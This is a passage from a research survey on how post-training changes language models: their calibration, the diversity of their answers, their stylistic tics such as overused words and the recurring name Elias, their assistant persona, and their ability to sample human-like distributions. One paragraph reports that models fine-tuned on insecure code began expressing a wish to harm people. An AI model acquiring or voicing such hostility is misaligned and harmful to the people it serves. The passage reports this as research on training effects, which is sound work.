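A base model's probabilities can also accurately reflect what people write but not what is true, as with the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that base models may be miscalibrated on those questions. Their own tests avoid this problem because the text to predict is a correct answer. Every prompt began with five worked examples, so the base models were in effect continuing an answer key, not imitating a typical member of the public. Question format also matters, since Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were fairly well calibrated even on TruthfulQA when they could see the possible answers.

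A doctor checking a diagnosis needs a model's confidence to match how often its factual answers are right. So does a company whose software passes on an assistant's answers only when their confidence is above some threshold. For both, the damage from preference training is serious but seems largely repairable. The company needs discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) as well as calibration, because it has to decide which answers a person should review.

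Someone who uses a model to simulate voters or negotiators needs probabilities that match what people do, including their mistakes. Some of the repairs could make that match worse. Fine-tuning on correct answers teaches a model to avoid people's mistakes. Yu and colleagues' reward spreads out a model's wrong answers, but people often share the same misconception.

Adjusting the temperature is more promising for simulation, because a developer can choose the setting that best fits human choices instead of correct answers. Researchers could try this on the tuned models that did badly on Psych-201. If a single temperature closed most of the gap in likelihood, the main problem would be overconfidence, which would be easy to correct. Temperature couldn't fix everything, though, because it never changes which response a model ranks first, and tuning also made those top guesses worse.

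## Which training stage removes variety, and how much of the loss is useful

Post-training usually makes a model's answers less varied. For example, if people order tea 70 percent of the time, a model might give "tea" a probability of 99 percent. That model is overconfident, and it also produces "tea" almost every time. The stage that removes the most variety differs between models, and some of the lost answers were wrong, so losing them does no harm.

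Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. West and Potts (2025) state a related result in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*.

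A base model isn't necessarily as varied as people, though, and preference training tends to widen the gap. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, compared ten open models with people on two tasks. In one, participants picked which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". They answered twice for each word, so that lasting differences between people could be separated from one person's inconsistency. In the other, they judged similarity, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. No model varied as much as people on the colours. Only a few did on the similarity judgements, and none of those had been through preference training. The preference-trained models were usually no more varied than the versions without that training, and sometimes less.

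### Different models, similar answers

Users who switch to another assistant for new ideas may get much the same ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They scored pairs of answers by the similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

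The raw similarity scores exaggerate how much models repeat themselves. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a language and a format, which raises their score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, so models do repeat themselves more than the shared request would explain.

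When asked for a metaphor involving time, the original models mentioned a river in 90 percent of their answers, and a newer set of 15 models did so in 81 percent. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Neither study compares base models with tuned ones, so the models' answers could be similar because of shared web text rather than post-training.

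Pooling models adds little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* scored 18 models on how close they came to the best possible set of 50 distinct, good answers. On real users' requests, the best single model reached 23.8 percent and the two best models together reached 25.6 percent. On a second set of prompts, the pair did slightly worse than the best model alone. Picking the best model for each request would give 33.0 percent, but that would require seeing every model's answers first. A trained program that chose from the request alone reached 26.3 percent.

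### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after every stage of Olmo 3's training, using 7-billion-parameter versions all trained from the same base model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Their main measure is embedding-based diversity, the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt.

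The Think route produces a model that reasons before it answers, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The changes at each stage, as a share of the base model's variety, were:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
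| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7% | 93% |

The training method alone does not determine how much variety a model loses. SFT used the same next-token objective on both routes but removed different amounts of variety. Think learned from the answers of two reasoning models, while Instruct learned from a similar number of answers from a wider range of sources. The effect of DPO also depended on what came before it. DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that Think still had after SFT, but more than a third of Instruct's.

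Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model, so the model first lost 62 percent of its variety and then regained 24 points on Instruct's broader data. Nobody knows how much variety that data would have removed if training had started from the base model. The two routes also used different preference pairs, and the study covers only one model size. Still, the recovery means that SFT can add variety as well as remove it.

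There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. SFT pulls a model towards the distribution that its examples come from, including how varied that distribution is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the collision probability C, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. It proves that for a target distribution P and a model Q,

|C(P) − C(Q)| ≤ √KL(P ‖ Q)

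If people order tea 70 percent of the time and coffee 30 percent, their collision probability (the chance that two random answers match) is 0.58. For a model that answers "tea" 90 percent of the time and "coffee" otherwise, it is 0.82. Next-token training reduces KL(P ‖ Q), the divergence between the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q, so with enough data it must bring the two collision probabilities together. The paper tested this on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning on real responses, three of four instruction-tuned models had typical collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. After fine-tuning on enough of them, all four came close to the human level. SFT therefore probably narrowed Olmo 3 because the training examples were narrow, not because SFT always narrows a model.

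The DPO results fit the structural view better. DPO lowered variety in 26 of the 30 combinations of route and task. Yet Think's last stage, which maximizes a score with no KL penalty, slightly raised variety, so maximizing a score doesn't always narrow a model further. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's variety had already fallen as low as it could, so the last stage could only explore. The pattern may not hold for other models. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found that variety fell at every stage of OLMo 2's training, including the last. They used a different measure, based on how hard the next answer to a prompt still is for a base model to predict after it has seen several others.

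RL-Zero's 93 percent is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety, because most of the RL-Zero models also improved little. Those models solved 50 to 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. The loss of variety also depended on the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88 percent.

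Longer training can do more damage. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, the share of hard test problems the model solved on the first attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

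Chen and colleagues attribute this to the problems the model is trained on. During training it makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, the chance of 256 failures in a row is about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't make new problems solvable, but it keeps increasing the probability of the solutions the model already produces most often. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Much of the loss of variety late in ordinary training therefore brought almost no gain in accuracy.

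### How much of the lost variety was error

Wrong answers tend to differ from one another more than right ones do, so a model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied without losing much of value. Karouzos and colleagues associate Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) with the view that the loss of variety is "just quality control". They tested this view on six tasks whose answers a program can check, measuring variety both among all 16 answers and among only the right ones, because removing mistakes can't explain a fall in variety among the right answers.

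They report that genuine narrowing made up 83 percent of the loss on IFEval, a set of requests with checkable conditions such as a word limit. The share was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on MBPP (short Python exercises), and below 10 percent on HumanEval (another programming test). However, the paper's average distances imply higher shares. On IFEval, Think's average distance fell by 0.153 among all answers and 0.146 among right ones. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a share of 95 percent. The same calculation gives 65 percent for MBPP.

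Another weakness of the comparison is that it counts a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's figure rests on fewer and probably easier prompts. The exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is large under either calculation. The contrast makes sense because a letter of under 200 words can say almost anything, which leaves plenty of harmless variety for training to remove, while a short program that passes its tests can take fewer forms.

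Board games offer a similar test, because several moves can be equally good. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), SFT made models play more accurately, but it often reduced variety more than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several of the best moves in each position, instead of one, preserved some of that variety at about the same level of play. In these games, part of the loss came from training examples that each showed only one good move.

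Variety is useful when someone can sample many answers and take the most common one. The Olmo 3 base model solved 56 percent of GSM8K problems with a single answer and 80 percent when 16 answers were put to a vote. Think solved 93 percent either way, because its 16 answers were nearly the same. Think is still the better choice for those problems, but losing the gain from voting matters more when a model is less reliable. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a version of Think without its reasoning both solved about 49 percent with a single answer. Voting added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for that version of Think.

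Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the greater variety of the RL-Zero model's right answers. Variety among its wrong answers may matter more, because the right answer wins a vote more easily when the wrong answers differ from each other. When a model keeps making the same error, voting selects that error. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score.

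Stories have no right answer, so nobody can divide the loss this way. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, preferred stories from the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The improvement didn't require a loss that large, because Instruct's stories already won 93 percent of the time after SFT. The later stages raised the win rate by only four points and removed another 14 percent of the base model's variety. The judge also compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize a model for repeatedly writing much the same story.

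Some of the largest losses came on questions that invite disagreement, such as those in PRISM, where Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. The normative view gives little reason to want this, because an assistant that stops giving one of two reasonable opinions isn't correcting a mistake. But the study didn't establish whether any opinions disappeared. According to a classifier that detects contradictions, Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed. That could be a real range of opinion or simple inconsistency.

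### More varied words, less varied meaning

This narrowing is easy to miss because a model's wording can become more varied at the same time. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. For example, "A cup of tea, please", "Might I trouble you for a brew?" and "I'd love some Earl Grey" are worded differently, but all ask for tea. SFT examples can teach a model to express a small range of ideas in many different ways.

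The sampling temperature may also partly explain the base model's low score for wording. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which can make a base model repeat phrases. At a temperature of 1, the base model's score on stories was 0.36.

Embeddings can also mislead in the other direction, by placing two answers close together because they share a topic, tone and format, even when the ideas differ, as with the river and the thief. Some of Olmo 3's measured loss of variety in meaning may therefore come from its answers converging on a common style. The same classifier found many contradictions between the tuned models' stories, so the plots weren't all the same.

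### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore variety

Raising the temperature T spreads out probabilities that training has concentrated, by replacing each token's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). This worked well for correcting the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, where it chooses among only a few letters. In open-ended text, the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Most of them make no sense at any given point, and a higher temperature makes them more likely.

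Suppose a tuned model gives "tea" a probability of 99 percent and "coffee" 0.5 percent, and spreads the other 0.5 percent evenly over 10,000 tokens that don't fit. At a temperature of 2, "tea" falls to 12 percent, but "coffee" rises only to 0.9 percent, while the tokens that don't fit rise to a total of 87 percent. A higher temperature raises the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor, and those tokens outnumber the good alternatives by thousands to one.

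Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that, across 14 models, a few good tokens get most of the probability, while many other good ones rank far lower, mixed with bad ones. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Many sampling methods cut off unlikely tokens, but a strict cutoff also drops good ones and a loose cutoff lets bad ones in.

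These losses multiply over the length of a text. If a cutoff discards 10 percent of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only 12 percent of the good texts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when good and bad tokens are mixed in this way, any cutoff that keeps the text sensible leaves a share of good texts that shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at ranking good tokens.

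In experiments, raising the sampling temperature has not given models human-like variety. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2 and used an adaptive cutoff, yet most answers from the same model stayed very similar. Murthy and colleagues found that adding unrelated or shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than raising the temperature or assigning personas did. None of these methods produced human-like variety, and the added noise often made answers incoherent. The Olmo 3 study is weaker evidence on this point because it varied the temperature only for the base model. That model's variety was 11 percent lower at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.

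Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers would become more varied if it didn't reason first. They conclude that the answers didn't on any task, but their figures show that summaries did. The average distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating the reference summary about 13 percent of the time instead of 38 percent, so some of the added variety was probably error.

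Changing the request works better than changing the temperature, because it can steer the model towards a different idea before it writes the first word. Verbalized sampling is one way to do this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler rewordings, such as telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery, on 15 models. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Karouzos and colleagues are probably right that methods applied after training can't fully undo the collapse.

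## The assistant's style and character compared with human writing

Assistants also write differently from people. They use denser grammar, overuse certain words and, in fiction, reuse the same few names and settings. Base models' grammar and vocabulary are much closer to people's, so post-training must cause much of the difference. It is harder to tell whether this comes from what raters reward or from what the example answers contain.

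### Dense sentences and rare words

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected thousands of human texts, from academic articles to podcasts and film scripts, and took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. Six models continued the first chunk, and the researchers compared each continuation with the one the person had written. They counted 66 features that linguists use to tell kinds of writing apart. Five of them show the pattern, with each model's rate given as a percentage of the human rate:

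| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("Smiling at the waiter, she ordered tea") | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nominalizations ("consumption", "development") | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Paired words or phrases ("warm and fragrant") | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 105% | 38% | 20% |
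| Hedges ("almost", "something like") | 1.3 | 92% | 67% | 63% |

The base model stayed close to the human rate on all five, while both tuned models departed from it in the same direction. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. The base models received only the text, but the tuned models were also told to continue it in the same style, tone and diction. That instruction should have helped the tuned models, yet they still matched the style less well.

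The tuned models' vocabulary shifted too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and it used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people do. On the normative view, the reduction in obscenities is an improvement, but the overuse of "tapestry" serves no obvious purpose. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models use a smaller range of words and phrases than people do and repeat certain phrases, such as "one of the most".

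The base models' writing was still distinguishable from people's. A classifier that used combinations of the 66 features told base Llama text from human text 93 to 94 percent of the time, almost matching its 95 to 96 percent for the tuned versions. A simpler classifier, which only added up the features one by one, was right about 76 percent of the time for the base models and 92 percent for the tuned ones. So the base models use each feature about as often as people do, but combine them differently. Some of their text was also defective, including one continuation that repeated the name Deborah 308 times.

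Asking a model to change less doesn't remove the assistant's style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote themselves, and a third more adjectives. When asked for only minimal edits to existing essays, models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, whereas people's own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that prompting only marginally reduced some differences from human style.

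### Whether raters reward the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback teaches models to overuse words such as "delve". They had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. "Underscore" rose from 4 uses per million words in the base model to 125 in the Instruct version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

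The researchers then imitated the collection of human feedback. Llama Instruct wrote many short abstracts from the same keywords, and they picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract contained many of the suspect words and the other few. They recruited 400 people, most of them in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices between paired abstracts remained, and 52.4 percent favoured the abstract with more of the suspect words.

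If the starting model wrote both versions equally often, even this slight preference would make the best model at a beta of 0.1 write the wordier version 72 percent of the time.

However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 percent is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. (The very small p-value they report for the regression compares the preference with zero, not with 50 percent.)

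The experiment also didn't test "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract containing it or any of 20 other notorious words. "Nuanced" had the largest proportional increase of any word, yet participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced". Participants may have learned by then to associate the word with AI, as Juzek and Ward suggest, or raters may never have rewarded it.

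Typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, doesn't easily explain these words either, since base models seldom use them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers full of such words could explain them. Juzek and Ward attribute the words to preference training, partly because nobody has shown that the other stages contribute, but their comparison of Base with Instruct models measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training.

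### Elias and the lighthouse

Repeated names in fiction are easier to trace because the developers of Olmo 3 have published its training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of Olmo 3, using bare requests such as "Write a story". Half the stories mentioned a lighthouse and a quarter mentioned an Elias. Eighty-eight percent contained at least one of 11 words (three names, seven occupations and "lighthouse").

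The models didn't pick up this habit from ordinary fiction. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels and 4 times in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data. It occurs 53 times per million words in the fiction used for post-training and 2,428 times in the models' stories.

Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, 3,053 (about 4 percent) contain one of the 11 words. The share is 3.0 percent in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the data for reinforcement learning. A model that reproduced its SFT examples would use these words in about 3 percent of its stories, so something else seems to have amplified them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so leaves harmless stories about lighthouse keepers. A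 modest preference would be enough to cause a large increase. If 63 percent of labellers preferred such stories to the others, the share would rise from 4 to 88 percent at a beta of 0.1.

But 3 percent may be the wrong baseline, because much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about existing games and cartoons, which presumably answers more specific requests. If Elias is common in answers to requests that give no details, imitation could explain more of the pattern. The DPO figure also counts only the preferred answers. If the rejected ones mention Elias just as often, DPO would do little to make the name more likely. Generating stories with Olmo 3's intermediate versions would show when the name becomes dominant.

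Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse study found where the words occur in the training documents but didn't show that those documents caused the habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates this finding when it describes the study as tracing the pattern end to end, from the stories back to the training documents.

Their own study used 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average, about as often as if the model had chosen evenly among 14 names. Banning the usual names only made other names common in their place, and many of those weren't real names. Verbalized sampling, which here meant asking for several sets of names with probabilities, cut the repetition by 89 percent, so the models must still have been able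 to produce many other names.

The displacement suggests that which name a model favours and how strongly it favours that name have separate causes. The preference for Elias in particular may come from example answers, while a general narrowing, which preference training could produce, makes one name dominate whichever names are available.

### One character by default

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned to simulate in pretraining. If post-training makes this character the default speaker, it could change the model's tone, opinions and vocabulary all at once.

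Some of the best evidence for the persona account comes from training on narrow tasks. When researchers trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. On the persona account, someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The account also predicts that the same code would do less damage if the prompt openly asked for insecure code, because a helpful programmer might then write it too. Experiments have confirmed this prediction.

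Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's character in models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. The dimension on which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default answers lay almost at the consultants' end of this dimension, but well inside the roles' range on the other dimensions.

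The researchers then computed the direction from the average role to the default assistant and called this direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's activations the opposite way made it more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 normally named its developer, but when its activations were pushed this way, it said it was born in São Paulo.

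Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predates post-training by taking it from tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and applying it to the base versions. The base models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapy, and less often with religious callings. They interpret this as a sign that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters already present in the base model. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the axis already had a similar meaning in the base models, not that post-training selects a ready-made character.

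It is also unclear how much of the assistant's style this explains. The dimensions that distinguish the roles account for 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. But asking models to write in a particular author's voice tended to move them away from the assistant's end of the axis, so character and style are connected. Researchers could measure how closely by moving a model along the axis and counting the participial clauses in its writing.

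Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, called "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then immediately called it correct, which few people would do. They attribute such behaviour to the model portraying its character badly. They may be right, but the account becomes hard to refute if human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour counts as poor acting. The forum version, *The persona selection model*, also leaves open whether models will remain like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning.

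If this account is broadly right, it partly supports both sides of the dispute about causes. A model that reliably speaks as one character necessarily has a narrower range of voices, as the structural view holds, but which character it is depends on the developers' data and choices.

### Passing for human for five minutes

If the other characters survive post-training, a prompt should be able to bring one back. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which a judge texted with a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the person in 73 percent of its games when it was instructed to play a human-like character, and Llama 3.1 405B in 56 percent with the same character. When the models were instructed only to convince the judge that they were human, the figures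 were 36 and 38 percent.

The character was a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world, mostly replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. These traits hide almost everything that gives an assistant away. They also suited the way people judged, because people asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games and most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts.

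The result is good evidence that a tuned model can drop the assistant's style in a short chat, but the 73 percent win rate also shows that the model didn't behave as people do. A perfect imitator would win half its games, because judges couldn't tell it from a person. Anyone who reversed the judges' verdicts would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73 percent of the time. The excess of 23 percentage points over chance means that the total variation distance between the model's conversations and people's was at least about 0.23.

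Even a win rate of exactly 50 percent wouldn't prove that GPT-4.5 matches people, because each judge met its character only once, in a game with a median length of eight messages. A judge can tell from one game whether a conversation is plausible, but not whether the model's conversations vary as people's do. GPT-4.5 played much the same teenager in every game, while the people it competed against were all different. A convincing character also doesn't make a model better at predicting decisions. On Psych-201, describing the participant barely changed the predictions.

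The judges weren't very reliable either. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, over a real person 23 percent of the time, in some cases because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. In an earlier version of the test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges talked to one partner at a time and identified real people as human only 67 percent of the time.

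Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the later result, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person. But judges decide partly by what they expect an AI to sound like, and a model playing a bored teenager sounds less like a polite, well-informed assistant than many real people do.

### Whether users want human-like text

Raters' preferences are only a rough guide to whether users like the assistant's style. OpenAI's labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but GPT-3 often failed to do what they asked, so their choices are weak evidence about style. Juzek and Ward's text pairs isolate wording much better, and raters showed at most a slight preference for the words the assistant uses unusually often. Juzek and Ward also cite research in which young people tended to prefer AI-generated responses to human ones.

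Many critics dislike how assistants write. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, calls AI writing "soulless" and "mediocre" in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026). Critics may be harsher because they know a machine wrote the text, a bias that *The human-authorship halo* (2025) investigates. Comparisons in which readers don't know the author are therefore better evidence, but a choice between two stories doesn't measure how tired readers would get of seeing the same character, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias, in many stories.

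What people want also depends on the task. They may be happy with a dense, impersonal summary, but when they ask a model to tidy up their essay, they usually want it to keep sounding like them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* concludes that models fail to infer and preserve such preferences.

Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, told Axios that even people who don't use AI are starting to write more like it, because they have got used to its polished, predictable language. If he is right, the gap in style between people and models could shrink even if no model gets better at imitating people, and future base models will learn some of the assistant's habits from human writing.

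## Whether one model can be both a good assistant and a faithful imitator

Post-training could erase what a model learned about people or only suppress it. If the knowledge is only suppressed, a different request or a little more training should bring it back. Recent experiments mostly suggest suppression. Several methods now restore human-like behaviour or variety, but few studies have checked whether the resulting model is still a useful assistant.

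### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A researcher who wants 100 simulated answers to a survey question can ask a model 100 times for one answer, or ask it once for the percentage of people who would give each answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee compared these approaches. They told GPT-4o to choose A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, and repeated the request 200 times. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it used the percentages only to pick the likelier letter. When they asked it to state the distribution, it gave 70 and 30.

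That description is weak evidence of knowledge, because the request already contained the numbers. A test on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a set of Pew polls, gives better evidence. The researchers described 100 people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and GPT-4o answered each question once as each person. The total variation distance between these answers and the real ones was 0.46. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentage of people who chose each answer reduced the distance to 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimated percentages were least accurate, their distance from the real answers was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the persona answers.

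In 57 percent of the persona-question pairs the researchers checked, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. People who share all six attributes still disagree with each other, and a persona that always gives one answer leaves out this disagreement, even though a single real person might be just as consistent. Raising the temperature couldn't restore it. In some of the tests with stated percentages, GPT-4o favoured one option so strongly that a 70 to 30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

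To find out when this failure develops, the researchers gave smaller open models five target distributions and measured how far their repeated choices were from each target:

| Model | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo 2 after SFT | 0.321 |
| OLMo 2 after DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo 2 after RLVR | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, more pretraining | 0.168 |
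| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.540 |

Sampling got worse at every stage of OLMo 2's post-training. Qwen2.5-Coder is a useful control, because its developers trained the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of additional tokens that weren't instructions, and it still sampled about as well as before. The failure therefore seems to come from training a model to follow instructions rather than from additional training alone. When the researchers made SFT's change to OLMo 2's weights 25 percent larger than in the released model, the distance rose from 0.317 to 0.410.

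Each stage builds on the previous one, so the table doesn't show what DPO would do to a base model. Preference optimization isn't necessary for the failure. A Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base version. The base models weren't reliable either. All three that the researchers compared with tuned versions failed on both of the more complicated five-option targets. The tuned Llama 3.1 was an exception on a 70 to 30 split, coming within 0.02 of it while its base version missed by 0.15.

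Small models may also lose some of their ability to describe people, as the smallest OLMo 2 model seemed to on SimBench. But the survey result is good evidence that a large assistant keeps much of the knowledge.

A developer can use that knowledge by asking the assistant for percentages and drawing from them with a random number generator. This is easy for one survey question, but to simulate a whole negotiation, the developer would have to ask again before every move, and errors in the percentages could build up. For people who need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between requests, which lowered the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any added variation would help a model that otherwise gives one answer, but this variation also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans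 closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68).

### Training that teaches only one side

A model may estimate correctly that 30 percent of people hold a view and still be unable to argue for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models could take a side that training had steered them away from. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question offered two reasonable actions at opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individual autonomy versus loyalty to the group.

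For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end. They then asked new questions in three ways. To measure default collapse, they asked which action the model would take, without naming a side. To measure steerability, they told it to follow one side and then the other, and counted a question only if it chose the right action both times. To measure recognition, they asked which action fitted a described side, again for both sides. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning:

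| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which action fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows the requested side in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

The collapse extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. DPO and RLHF also reduced steerability. With DPO, steerability stayed above 80 percent at a beta of 2 but fell below 25 percent at 0.05, which is within the range developers typically use.

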